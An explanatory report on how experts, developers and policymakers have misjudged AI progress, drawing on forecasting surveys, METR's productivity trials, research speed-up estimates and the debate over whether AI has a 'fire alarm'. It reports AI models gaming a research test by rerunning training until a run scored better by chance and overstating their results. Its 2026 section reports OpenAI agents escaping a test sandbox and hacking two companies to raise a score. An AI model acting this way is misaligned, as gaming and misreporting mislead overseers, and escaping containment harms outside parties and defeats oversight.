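*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that wording changed researchers' answers far more than that eventful year did. In 2023, their forecast was 2047 for the automation of all tasks but 2116 for the automation of all occupations. The two milestones are nearly the same, yet the 69-year gap between the dates is about five times the shift from 2060 to 2047. Researchers also gave later dates when asked for the probability by a certain year than when asked for the year in which a certain probability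 would be reached. In 2023, they put machines that do every task 34 years away under the first wording and 17 under the second.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander checked the shorter-range forecasts against events up to 2023. He found that the 2016 group had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. The 2022 group had been too pessimistic about all nine milestones that AI had reached, including the essay, which they had not expected until 2025.

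The nine milestones that AI had reached by 2023 all came earlier than the 2022 group's median dates, but none could have come late, because those dates were all in 2024 or later. The group's probabilities are better evidence that it underestimated progress. It had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. Well-calibrated forecasts for the 32 milestones on the list would have produced about three such surprises at most.

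Some of those surprises had already happened when the researchers were surveyed. AI beat top poker players in 2019, but in 2022 the researchers expected this to happen in 2027. They also expected the first AI able to write a simple sorting program in 2025, four years after Alexander's judges thought it had happened. Like Meikle's public, these published AI researchers placed past achievements in the future. Alexander considers whether the trick questions confused them, but points out that they did no better on five tasks they thought were four to ten years away, which ChatGPT first managed three months after the survey.

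Alexander's verdict on the 2016 group now looks too favorable. That group did not expect AI to prove publishable new theorems until 2066, and the 2022 group expected it in 2037. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

### Forecasts that were too high

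*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its quantitative predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also think the scenario overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025. The scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualized revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was roughly $20 billion.

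Predictions by famous people have done worse. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of them. Only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did not make radiologists obsolete, or become smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. A prediction that misses its deadline may also be only slightly wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025. It was not, but Anthropic's leaders have since reported that share for their own company.

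Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored how well several groups predicted AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Readers had said that Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 repeated industry hype, but progress was faster than those forecasts predicted.

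### Revisions in 2026

Forecasters who follow AI closely have moved their dates earlier in 2026. In January, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave late 2029 as the median date by which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding, and his colleague Eli Lifland gave early 2032. By April they had moved these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Both now assumed a shorter doubling time for METR's time horizon because new models had followed the faster recent trend. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the time horizon that an AI would need for the job from three years to one.

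*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in August. In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of that happening before 2029 at only 50%. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The most aggressive version of the project's model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance.

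If forecasters use all their evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Three revisions in the same direction could mean that they reacted too little to each piece of news. But three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance, and this group had previously revised in the opposite direction, from a scenario set in 2027 to medians of 2029 and later.

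Ajeya Cotra underestimated AI progress by a smaller margin. In January 2026, Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. Those odds implied that AI would do about five of the ten by the end of the year, and about three by mid-August. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra counts roughly four by mid-August. AI had finished a Pokémon game and got full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad, could probably make a simple visual novel, and had arguably done publishable work in mathematics. It was nowhere near able to organize a wedding. Cotra concludes that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than predicted, even though people Cotra respects had called the predictions too bold at the time.

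### Whether linearizing explains the errors

If O'Neill and colleagues are right that people expect AI to progress linearly, people should underestimate it by more when they forecast further ahead and when the quantity they are forecasting grows faster. The guesses about $1 followed this pattern.

The benchmark forecasts don't follow this pattern. Hypermind's forecast for MATH in 2022 was too low by a factor of four. The same forecasters predicted just over 50% for 2025, which can't be too low by more than a factor of two, because no score can exceed 100%. This ceiling makes benchmarks a poor test of the theory over long periods. They are also a poor test over one year, because linear and exponential forecasts barely differ by then. Someone who had doubled the MATH score of 6.9% would have predicted 13.8% and missed by almost as much as the forecasters did.

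Revenue has no such ceiling, and forecasters did badly underestimate it, but they seem to have allowed for compounding. The survey gave them a figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' revenue, and they forecast $16 billion, or 3.4 times as much. Revenue at the leading AI companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024, by Todd's figures, so the forecasters were expecting about the same percentage growth again. Their forecast was too low because the $4.7 billion was out of date (the true figure was about $6.4 billion) and because growth then sped up to 4.8-fold. If they had started from the true figure and added the previous year's gain in dollars, they would have predicted only about $11 billion.

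If people linearize exponential growth, their forecasts should be far too late, but the forecasts should also move earlier very quickly. Suppose a quantity starts at 1, doubles every year and will reach 1,024 in year 10. Someone who assumes that every future year will add as much as the latest one will predict in year 5 that it will reach 1,024 in year 67. In year 6 they will predict year 36, in year 7 year 21, and in year 8 year 14.

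AI researchers' forecasts did not follow the linearizer's pattern between 2016 and 2022. Their date for machines that can do every task moved one year earlier, and for 15 of the 18 specific tasks included in all three AI Impacts surveys, the 2022 and 2023 dates were later than the 2016 ones. Alexander thinks many respondents pick a distance that sounds reasonable, such as six years for a hard problem, and repeat it each time they are asked. If researchers had done only that, every date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. The median task date moved three years later, about half of what Alexander's explanation predicts. The date for machines that can do every task then moved 13 years earlier in 2023, which looks more like the linearizer's pattern, but a surprise as large as ChatGPT could have shifted anyone's forecast that much.

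The 2023 survey contains a more direct check. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own field had come towards human level since they joined it, then extended that progress in a straight line. The median projection reached human level in 19 years. When asked how long it would take for machines to be able to do every task, the researchers said 24 years. The two numbers don't conflict, because reaching human level in every field should take longer than in one. But they provide no evidence that the researchers were wrong because they assumed straight-line progress, and most of the researchers said progress in their field had been speeding up.

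Most of the misses have simpler explanations than exponential growth bias. People didn't know what AI could already do, started from an old number, or gave too little weight to a sudden jump such as Minerva's. Forecasters who extended the right trend underestimated progress when growth sped up. Exponential growth bias could still distort forecasts that run for decades, where the experiments suggest the errors would be largest, but it is too early to check those forecasts.

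No participant in these studies took both a test of growth bias and a test about AI. Meikle gave the question about $1 to one sample and the questions about AI to others, and the forecasting surveys did not measure growth bias. A researcher could give the same people a neutral growth problem and the recent history of an AI measure with no upper limit, then ask them to forecast that measure one, two and four years ahead. If linear extrapolation causes low AI forecasts, the people who do worst on the neutral problem should give the lowest forecasts, and the gap between their forecasts and other people's should grow with each added year.

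## How developers and researchers judge AI's effect on their own work

Programmers and AI researchers use AI tools every day but may still misjudge how much the tools help. METR knows of only one study that compared developers' own estimates with a controlled measurement, and the developers in it got the direction of the effect wrong.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 programmers. They all regularly contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and help improve) and had worked on them for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.

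A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developers could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so splitting the work into smaller pieces or producing longer code with AI could not make them look more productive.

The developers forecast that AI would reduce their time on tasks by 24%, and afterwards believed the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI than without it. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers predicting 38%.

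The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and even the low end contradicts what the developers believed. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the rest. They warn that the result may not apply to other kinds of work, since these developers knew their projects extremely well and had less to gain from help.

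This error is not exponential growth bias, because the developers were judging an average, not a growing quantity. A simpler explanation is that a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

### Why the 2025 result is out of date

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. Tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI and new developers 4% less. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown.

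METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were missing from the study. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour made it easier to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had chosen not to submit some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

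Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, which is 27.5% overall. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, it will show a saving of only 5%.

The pseudonymous blogger TFD reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers may therefore have some idea of which tasks AI helps with, even if they misjudge how much it helps.

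The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025. Developers have since taken up agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task while the developer does something else. METR believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, and its later pilot found a large gain between two models released that year. Nobody has repeated the comparison between developers' beliefs and the measured effect with these tools, so the misperception may have shrunk, grown or reversed.

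### What people report about themselves

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately how AI affected the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ, because someone might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of days, but not have bothered to build it without AI. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question.

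METR has reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the published work of two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic or too cautious, and METR thinks the first is slightly more likely.

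Surveys inside AI companies have been smaller. Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for its reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and polled 130 on Slack for its report on Claude Mythos. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its size, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

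In August, the AI Futures Project compared several of these estimates to choose a figure for its own forecasts. Cotra (2026) added a more recent one in November, writing in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic staff had informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain from the company's internal models.

| Estimate | What it covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial | Time spent on open-source tasks | 1.04 to 1.2 |
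| Ryan Greenblatt, private estimate | All labour in AI research | 1.7 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, median estimate | Coding | 2 |
| METR's survey | Self-reported speed | 3 |
| Anthropic's April survey | Self-reported gain | 4 |
| Anthropic staff, informal reports | Self-reported gain from internal models | about 12 |

Some of this spread is real, since the tools improved during the year and Anthropic's staff can use models that nobody outside the company has. But the self-reports are higher than the other estimates, and the 2025 trial gives a reason to doubt them.

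### From faster coding to faster research

Even if someone correctly reports that they code five times faster, their research may not go five times faster. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Making one part of a project faster speeds up the whole project by less, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding is half of a ten-hour project and becomes five times faster, the coding takes one hour and the other work still takes five. The project then takes six hours instead of ten, which is 1.67 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the project would be only twice as fast.

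| Speed-up in coding | Whole project, if coding is half the work | Whole project, if coding is 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.2 |

Readers can also use the formula to check large claims. For researchers to get through their work 12 times as fast, AI has to speed up at least 11/12 of it, or about 92%, because the part left at the old pace can take up no more than 1/12 of the original time. Writing code is only part of that work. Epoch AI has divided the research work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far AI can automate it.

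The formula assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. In practice, they do more of the tasks that AI has made faster, which is why speed and value differ in METR's survey. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also suggests in his newsletter, Import AI, that people will improve the quality of the work that AI has not yet taken over. A project might then take just as long but produce a better result.

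Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, as in Greenblatt's model. The formula leaves this out unless time spent waiting for chips is counted as part of the work.

### How much faster one laboratory is moving

METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before avoids some of these problems, because it starts from the models' test scores instead of employees' impressions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

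Other ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration. This doesn't fully answer Tadepalli's objection, which was about the computing power used for experiments. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025 than they do now.

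Lifland and colleagues used METR's report to estimate how fast Anthropic's progress would be if AI's help were the only thing that had changed, and got 1.7 times the historical pace. The index is rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributes perhaps 80% of that 0.9 increase to AI, or about 0.7. The estimate is therefore subject to the uncertainty in both of METR's figures. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it puts Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

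Cotra asks how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall rate of progress. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms, and their growth rates add. If each used to supply half of the growth and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments does not grow any faster, researchers have to work nine times (3²) as fast.

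Cotra gives a range of four to nine, then raises the figure to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but the match is weak evidence that either number is right, because squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the starting estimate. By the same calculation, researchers would have to work about 2.6 times as fast if progress were 1.3 times as fast, and 25 times as fast if progress were three times as fast.

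Anthropic's own estimate is close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

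The difference between 1.97 and two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra notes that Anthropic has since told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and thinks it already has. The estimates are too uncertain to determine exactly when the company crosses the threshold.

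### Whether AI can do the research alone

An AI that is close to doing AI research without people should be able to find methods like those people have recently found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested this. The researchers chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training method from a recent paper in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the paper, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a method as good.

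On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training considerably, and the figure fell to 15% after the researchers adjusted for this and excluded gains from outside the task's rules. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and in their write-ups they overstated how strong and original their results were.

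Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, appeared to know the paper already but still did not match its results. Having the right idea was not enough, because they also had trouble carrying it out. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies and points out that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

Anthropic could still have doubled its pace despite these failures, because AI can greatly speed up people who choose the ideas and check the results. A twelvefold gain is harder to reconcile with them, because everything AI can't speed up would have to fit into a twelfth of the original working time. But Epoch's test covers only one method, and Anthropic's staff have stronger models. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

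The models' misleading write-ups could also lead researchers who rely on them to overestimate how much the models contributed. The researchers would discover the error only by spending time checking the work.

### How the biases might act inside a laboratory

None of these studies tested developers for exponential growth bias, overreaction or normalcy bias, so any account of how these biases affect them is an inference from other fields. METR's survey comes closest to showing how people extend a trend in their own work. The median respondent put AI's effect on the value of their work at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Both simple ways of extending the trend give a higher figure: adding the last year's gain again gives 2.7 times, and repeating its percentage growth gives 3.1 times.

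The forecast is below even the straight line, as linearizing combined with trend damping would predict, but it may also be sensible. If coding is half of someone's work and becomes two, four and then eight times as fast, their work overall becomes 1.33, 1.6 and 1.78 times as fast, so each doubling adds less than the one before. The figure for 2025 also comes from memory, and one year is too short to distinguish the shapes of growth reliably.

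People may also underestimate growth because they notice how many hours they save rather than how many times faster they work. If AI cuts a ten-hour task to five hours, then to two and a half, then to one and a quarter, the speed doubles each time but the saving halves. An employee who judges by time saved will feel that the gains are running out, even though a manager who counts finished experiments may see the number double each time.

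A striking release could push judgments the other way if people expect every later release to bring an equally large jump. People in the persistence experiments made a similar mistake when they carried too much of a temporary change forward, although a new model's abilities are lasting. Kokotajlo shortened his forecast after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, which might be an example of this mistake or a reasonable response to new evidence.

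The same group had recently revised its forecast in the opposite direction. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then. Eleven months later, the 1.7-fold estimate surprised them. METR's report is a better reason to change a forecast than one impressive model, because it draws on a year of scores and 11 weeks of access to the company, although a reversal that large looks like overreaction to one piece of news or the other.

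Normalcy bias would look less familiar in a laboratory, where there may be no clear warning to ignore. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) says that the vast majority of people Clark meets at leading laboratories now code entirely through AI systems. Once everyone works this way, employees may compare this month with last month instead of with 2024, and a pace that would have alarmed them before may seem ordinary. A developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

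That developer had clearly noticed how much the tool helped. Respondents to METR's survey had too, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. But people can value a tool highly without noticing that research as a whole is speeding up. It would be evidence of normalcy bias if employees accepted a measurement such as METR's and still expected the next few years to be like the last few. Nobody has published a survey of employees on this question.

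### What incentives add

Incentives could bias these judgments in either direction. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR did its work while Anthropic was preparing to go public and its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. Rapid progress may attract investors, which would benefit employees who own shares. But a company that says it has crossed its own safety threshold invites calls for stricter precautions, so it also has a reason to report a number just below that threshold of two.

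Outside evaluators have fewer such incentives, but they depend on the companies. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but it uses the models for free and needs the companies' permission to see internal data. The terms of the Anthropic assessment let the company remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says Anthropic described its redactions as a way to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions prevent readers from checking whether the hidden evidence supports the estimate of AI's share.

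People can also misjudge AI's help without any such incentive. METR paid the 16 developers in its first trial the same $150 an hour whether or not they could use AI, and they still believed it had saved them time.

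## How policymakers receive growth forecasts and warnings about AI

Officials seldom measure AI progress themselves. They hear about it from forecasters, evaluators and the companies that build AI. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argues that most policymakers judged AI by what it could do at the time. He says AI companies could see where the trend was heading, while to others the technology looked more like the latest consumer app. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, attributes repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness".

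Neither essay reports tests of officials, and FAI's main example, the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons, doesn't match its diagnosis. People who extend an S-curve haven't mistaken compounding for linear growth, even if they are wrong about where the curve levels off.

Amodei also gives a different reason for inaction. He says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a law written then might have missed them. Anthropic expected exponential progress but still concluded that transparency rules were the right approach for the time being.

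Slow lawmaking is a problem whatever officials believe about AI progress. If a bill takes two years to pass and METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 110 days, AI systems will by then complete tasks about 100 times as long as those they could complete when drafting began. If the horizon doubles every seven months instead, the tasks will be about 11 times as long. A legislator who ignores compounding will write rules for much weaker systems than those the law will govern.

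### Policy training and nonlinear problems

Dutt and Gonzalez, in *Responding Linearly in Nonlinear Problems*, tested whether a background in policy helps people with problems of this general kind. They recruited 67 people online, 23 of whom had or were studying for degrees in politics, policy, economics, business or law. These were not officials, and the average age of the whole sample was 25. The problem concerned how long carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, which Dutt and Gonzalez calculate as

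lifetime in years = 100 / percentage removed each year

If oceans and plants remove 2% a year, the lifetime is 50 years. At 1% it is 100 years, and at 0.5% it is 200, so the same drop in removal adds far more years when removal is already low. Participants saw the five drops below and ranked them by how much each would lengthen the lifetime.

| Removal falls from | To | Size of drop | Years added | Correct rank | Rank by size of drop |
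|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2 | 667 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.7 | 389 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.3 | 75 | 3 | 4 |
| 2.2% | 1.1% | 1.1 | 45 | 4 | 1 |
| 2.1% | 1.2% | 0.9 | 36 | 5 | 2 |

Nobody in the experiment ranked all five correctly. Some participants got a hint to convert the percentages into years. Without the hint, eight of the ten people with a policy background and 22 of the 25 others used a shortcut that Dutt and Gonzalez class as linear, such as ranking by the size of the drop. With the hint, seven of 13 people with a policy background did. The groups were too small to show whether the hint made a difference.

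The formula is a reciprocal, so the experiment doesn't test exponential growth. The "linear" shortcuts also include ranking by ratio, such as noticing that 0.9 is 4.5 times 0.2 but 0.3 is only three times 0.1. Ranking by ratio is wrong here but right for exponential growth, where equal ratios take equal times, so some of these participants might have done well on a compounding problem. Still, the result suggests that a policy degree does little to stop people from using a tempting shortcut. Dutt and Gonzalez think such errors may encourage governments to wait and see on climate change, though they didn't ask participants what governments should do. Officials also have more than ten minutes to decide and can ask an analyst.

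### Why Britain acted late on COVID-19

Inquiries into the pandemic examined real decisions made while infections were doubling. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in November 2025 that Britain's governments had done "too little, too late" and called February 2020 a "lost month". It cited modelling in which a lockdown on 16 March, a week earlier, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, nearly half the total.

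The finding shows that delay was harmful, but it doesn't show that ministers misjudged exponential growth, since they also had poor data. On 16 March Prime Minister Boris Johnson told the public that cases could double every five or six days, but later estimates put the doubling time nearer three. A week's delay multiplies cases by 2.2 if they double every six days, and by five if they double every three. Someone who did the arithmetic correctly with the official figure would still have badly underestimated how much cases would grow during the delay.

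Part of the delay before England's lockdown was deliberate. Two House of Commons committees found in *Coronavirus: lessons learned to date* (2021) that the government had chosen a gradual approach on scientific advice. Advisers worried that people would tire of restrictions, and that suppressing the spring wave completely would lead to a worse one in winter. The committees judged this a serious mistake, but it concerned behaviour and strategy as well as speed. Legal limits explain little of the delay, because ministers imposed the lockdown under a 1984 public health law. Growth bias may still have contributed, but nobody tested the decision-makers for it.

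The same four causes could delay action on AI, and each would leave different traces in the record.

| Cause of delay | What the record would show | How it could look for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged growth | Officials had the right growth rate but expected far too little growth | They accept METR's doubling time but plan for systems slightly better than today's |
| Poor data | They calculated correctly from a wrong or missing figure | Companies withhold the evidence on how much AI speeds up research |
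| Legal limits | They wanted to act but lacked the power | No law lets them block a dangerous training run |
| Deliberate trade-off | They expected the danger and put another goal first | They fear that slowing down would hand the lead to China |

Teaching officials about compounding would help only with the first.

### The argument that AI has no fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argues that no event before advanced AI arrives will make everyone agree it is time to act. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He starts from the smoke-filled room experiment, where, in his reading, people stayed seated because they were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears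 it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why AI progress won't produce such a moment. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright said that powered flight was 50 years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. Outsiders know less than the people on the leading project, so they will notice even later how close it is.

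AI researchers also tend to judge how far off AGI is by how hard their work feels. It always feels hard because companies pay them to do what current tools can barely manage, but better tools may make the same work easy within a few years. At one conference, Yudkowsky asked panelists who considered AGI far off to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers.

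Finally, each AI milestone can be explained in a way that makes it seem less significant. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. People can dispute any later sign of progress in the same way.

Yudkowsky concludes that people waiting for a clear signal will wait until it is too late. He suggests they test themselves by imagining that everyone on Earth agreed that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a given number of years, and also agreed on the right response. If acting would then feel much easier, uncertainty about the date was not what had been holding them back.

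### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), from the group behind the AI Impacts surveys, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious but doubts that fire alarms solve the problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do.

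Grace thinks that when fire alarms do work, they work for more ordinary reasons. They wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, or give people a reason other than their own fear to look for a fire. In schools and dormitories, people leave because an authority requires it. Whoever wrote that rule was away from the scene and wrote it long before any fire, so they could be cautious without looking frightened.

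Grace argues that concern normally builds in steps before a group acts. One person asks casually whether anyone can smell something, another agrees, and a third gets up to look. Each step makes the next less embarrassing. Grace knows of no single alarm that started action on the ozone hole, or on the risks of recombinant DNA (splicing genes from different organisms), where concern began with a few scientists and spread despite opposition. Concern can later become associated with one political side, so that half of society is embarrassed to express it and the rest are embarrassed not to.

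The two accounts lead to different advice. Yudkowsky wants people to act despite their uncertainty, because it won't go away. Grace wants them to keep reading the evidence while correcting for a bias towards calm. She also points out that the experiments don't prove this bias exists, since groups might judge real dangers better than individuals do.

### What happened in 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. The incident is the closest thing to an alarm so far. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused its model training.

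People could still argue about what the incident meant, as Yudkowsky predicted. Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the incident is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe, but this is a claim about systems that don't exist yet.

Yudkowsky was less accurate about the heads of major AI research groups, whom he expected to keep publishing articles against alarm until the end. Instead, after Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Grace's account fits these events better, because each leader who spoke made it easier for the next to do so. Grace also anticipated that people would split into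 sides. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" to supporters of President Trump.

But Grace's account is hard to prove wrong, because it is consistent with concern that escalates quickly, slowly or not at all. It also gives no reason to think that a group's concern will finish escalating before the danger arrives, which matters more for a fast-growing danger than it did for the ozone hole.

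The two views also conflict over whether it was a mistake to wait earlier. Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that useful work was already possible, and that anyone who wanted to wait should have a schedule of what to start and when. Amodei's argument is a reasonable defence of delaying a pause in training, but it is weaker as a defence of delaying legislation and inspection, which take years to set up.

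### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as SmarterX, an AI training company, quotes it. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

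*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the number of signatories on the first day. By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). About 86% of them had therefore signed by the end of the first day, before they could see much of the public reaction. It seems more likely that they had already discussed it in private than that they slowly gained courage as others signed.

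The letter's warning had a visible cue that officials could check without relying on OpenAI, because the agents had attacked outside companies. The protective action was much less definite. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the signers as wanting tools for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary". OpenAI's statement of support, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, put the need "at some point in the future". Lindell and Perry found that people tend to wait passively when there is no deadline for acting on a danger, and an official could read this letter and reasonably do nothing that month.

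Officials were also hearing other messages. Willison describes another open letter from the same period, which defended the tradition of building on existing technologies. Anthropic did not sign it and replied with its own position on open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, stressing the risk of misuse.

### Amodei's calls to slow down

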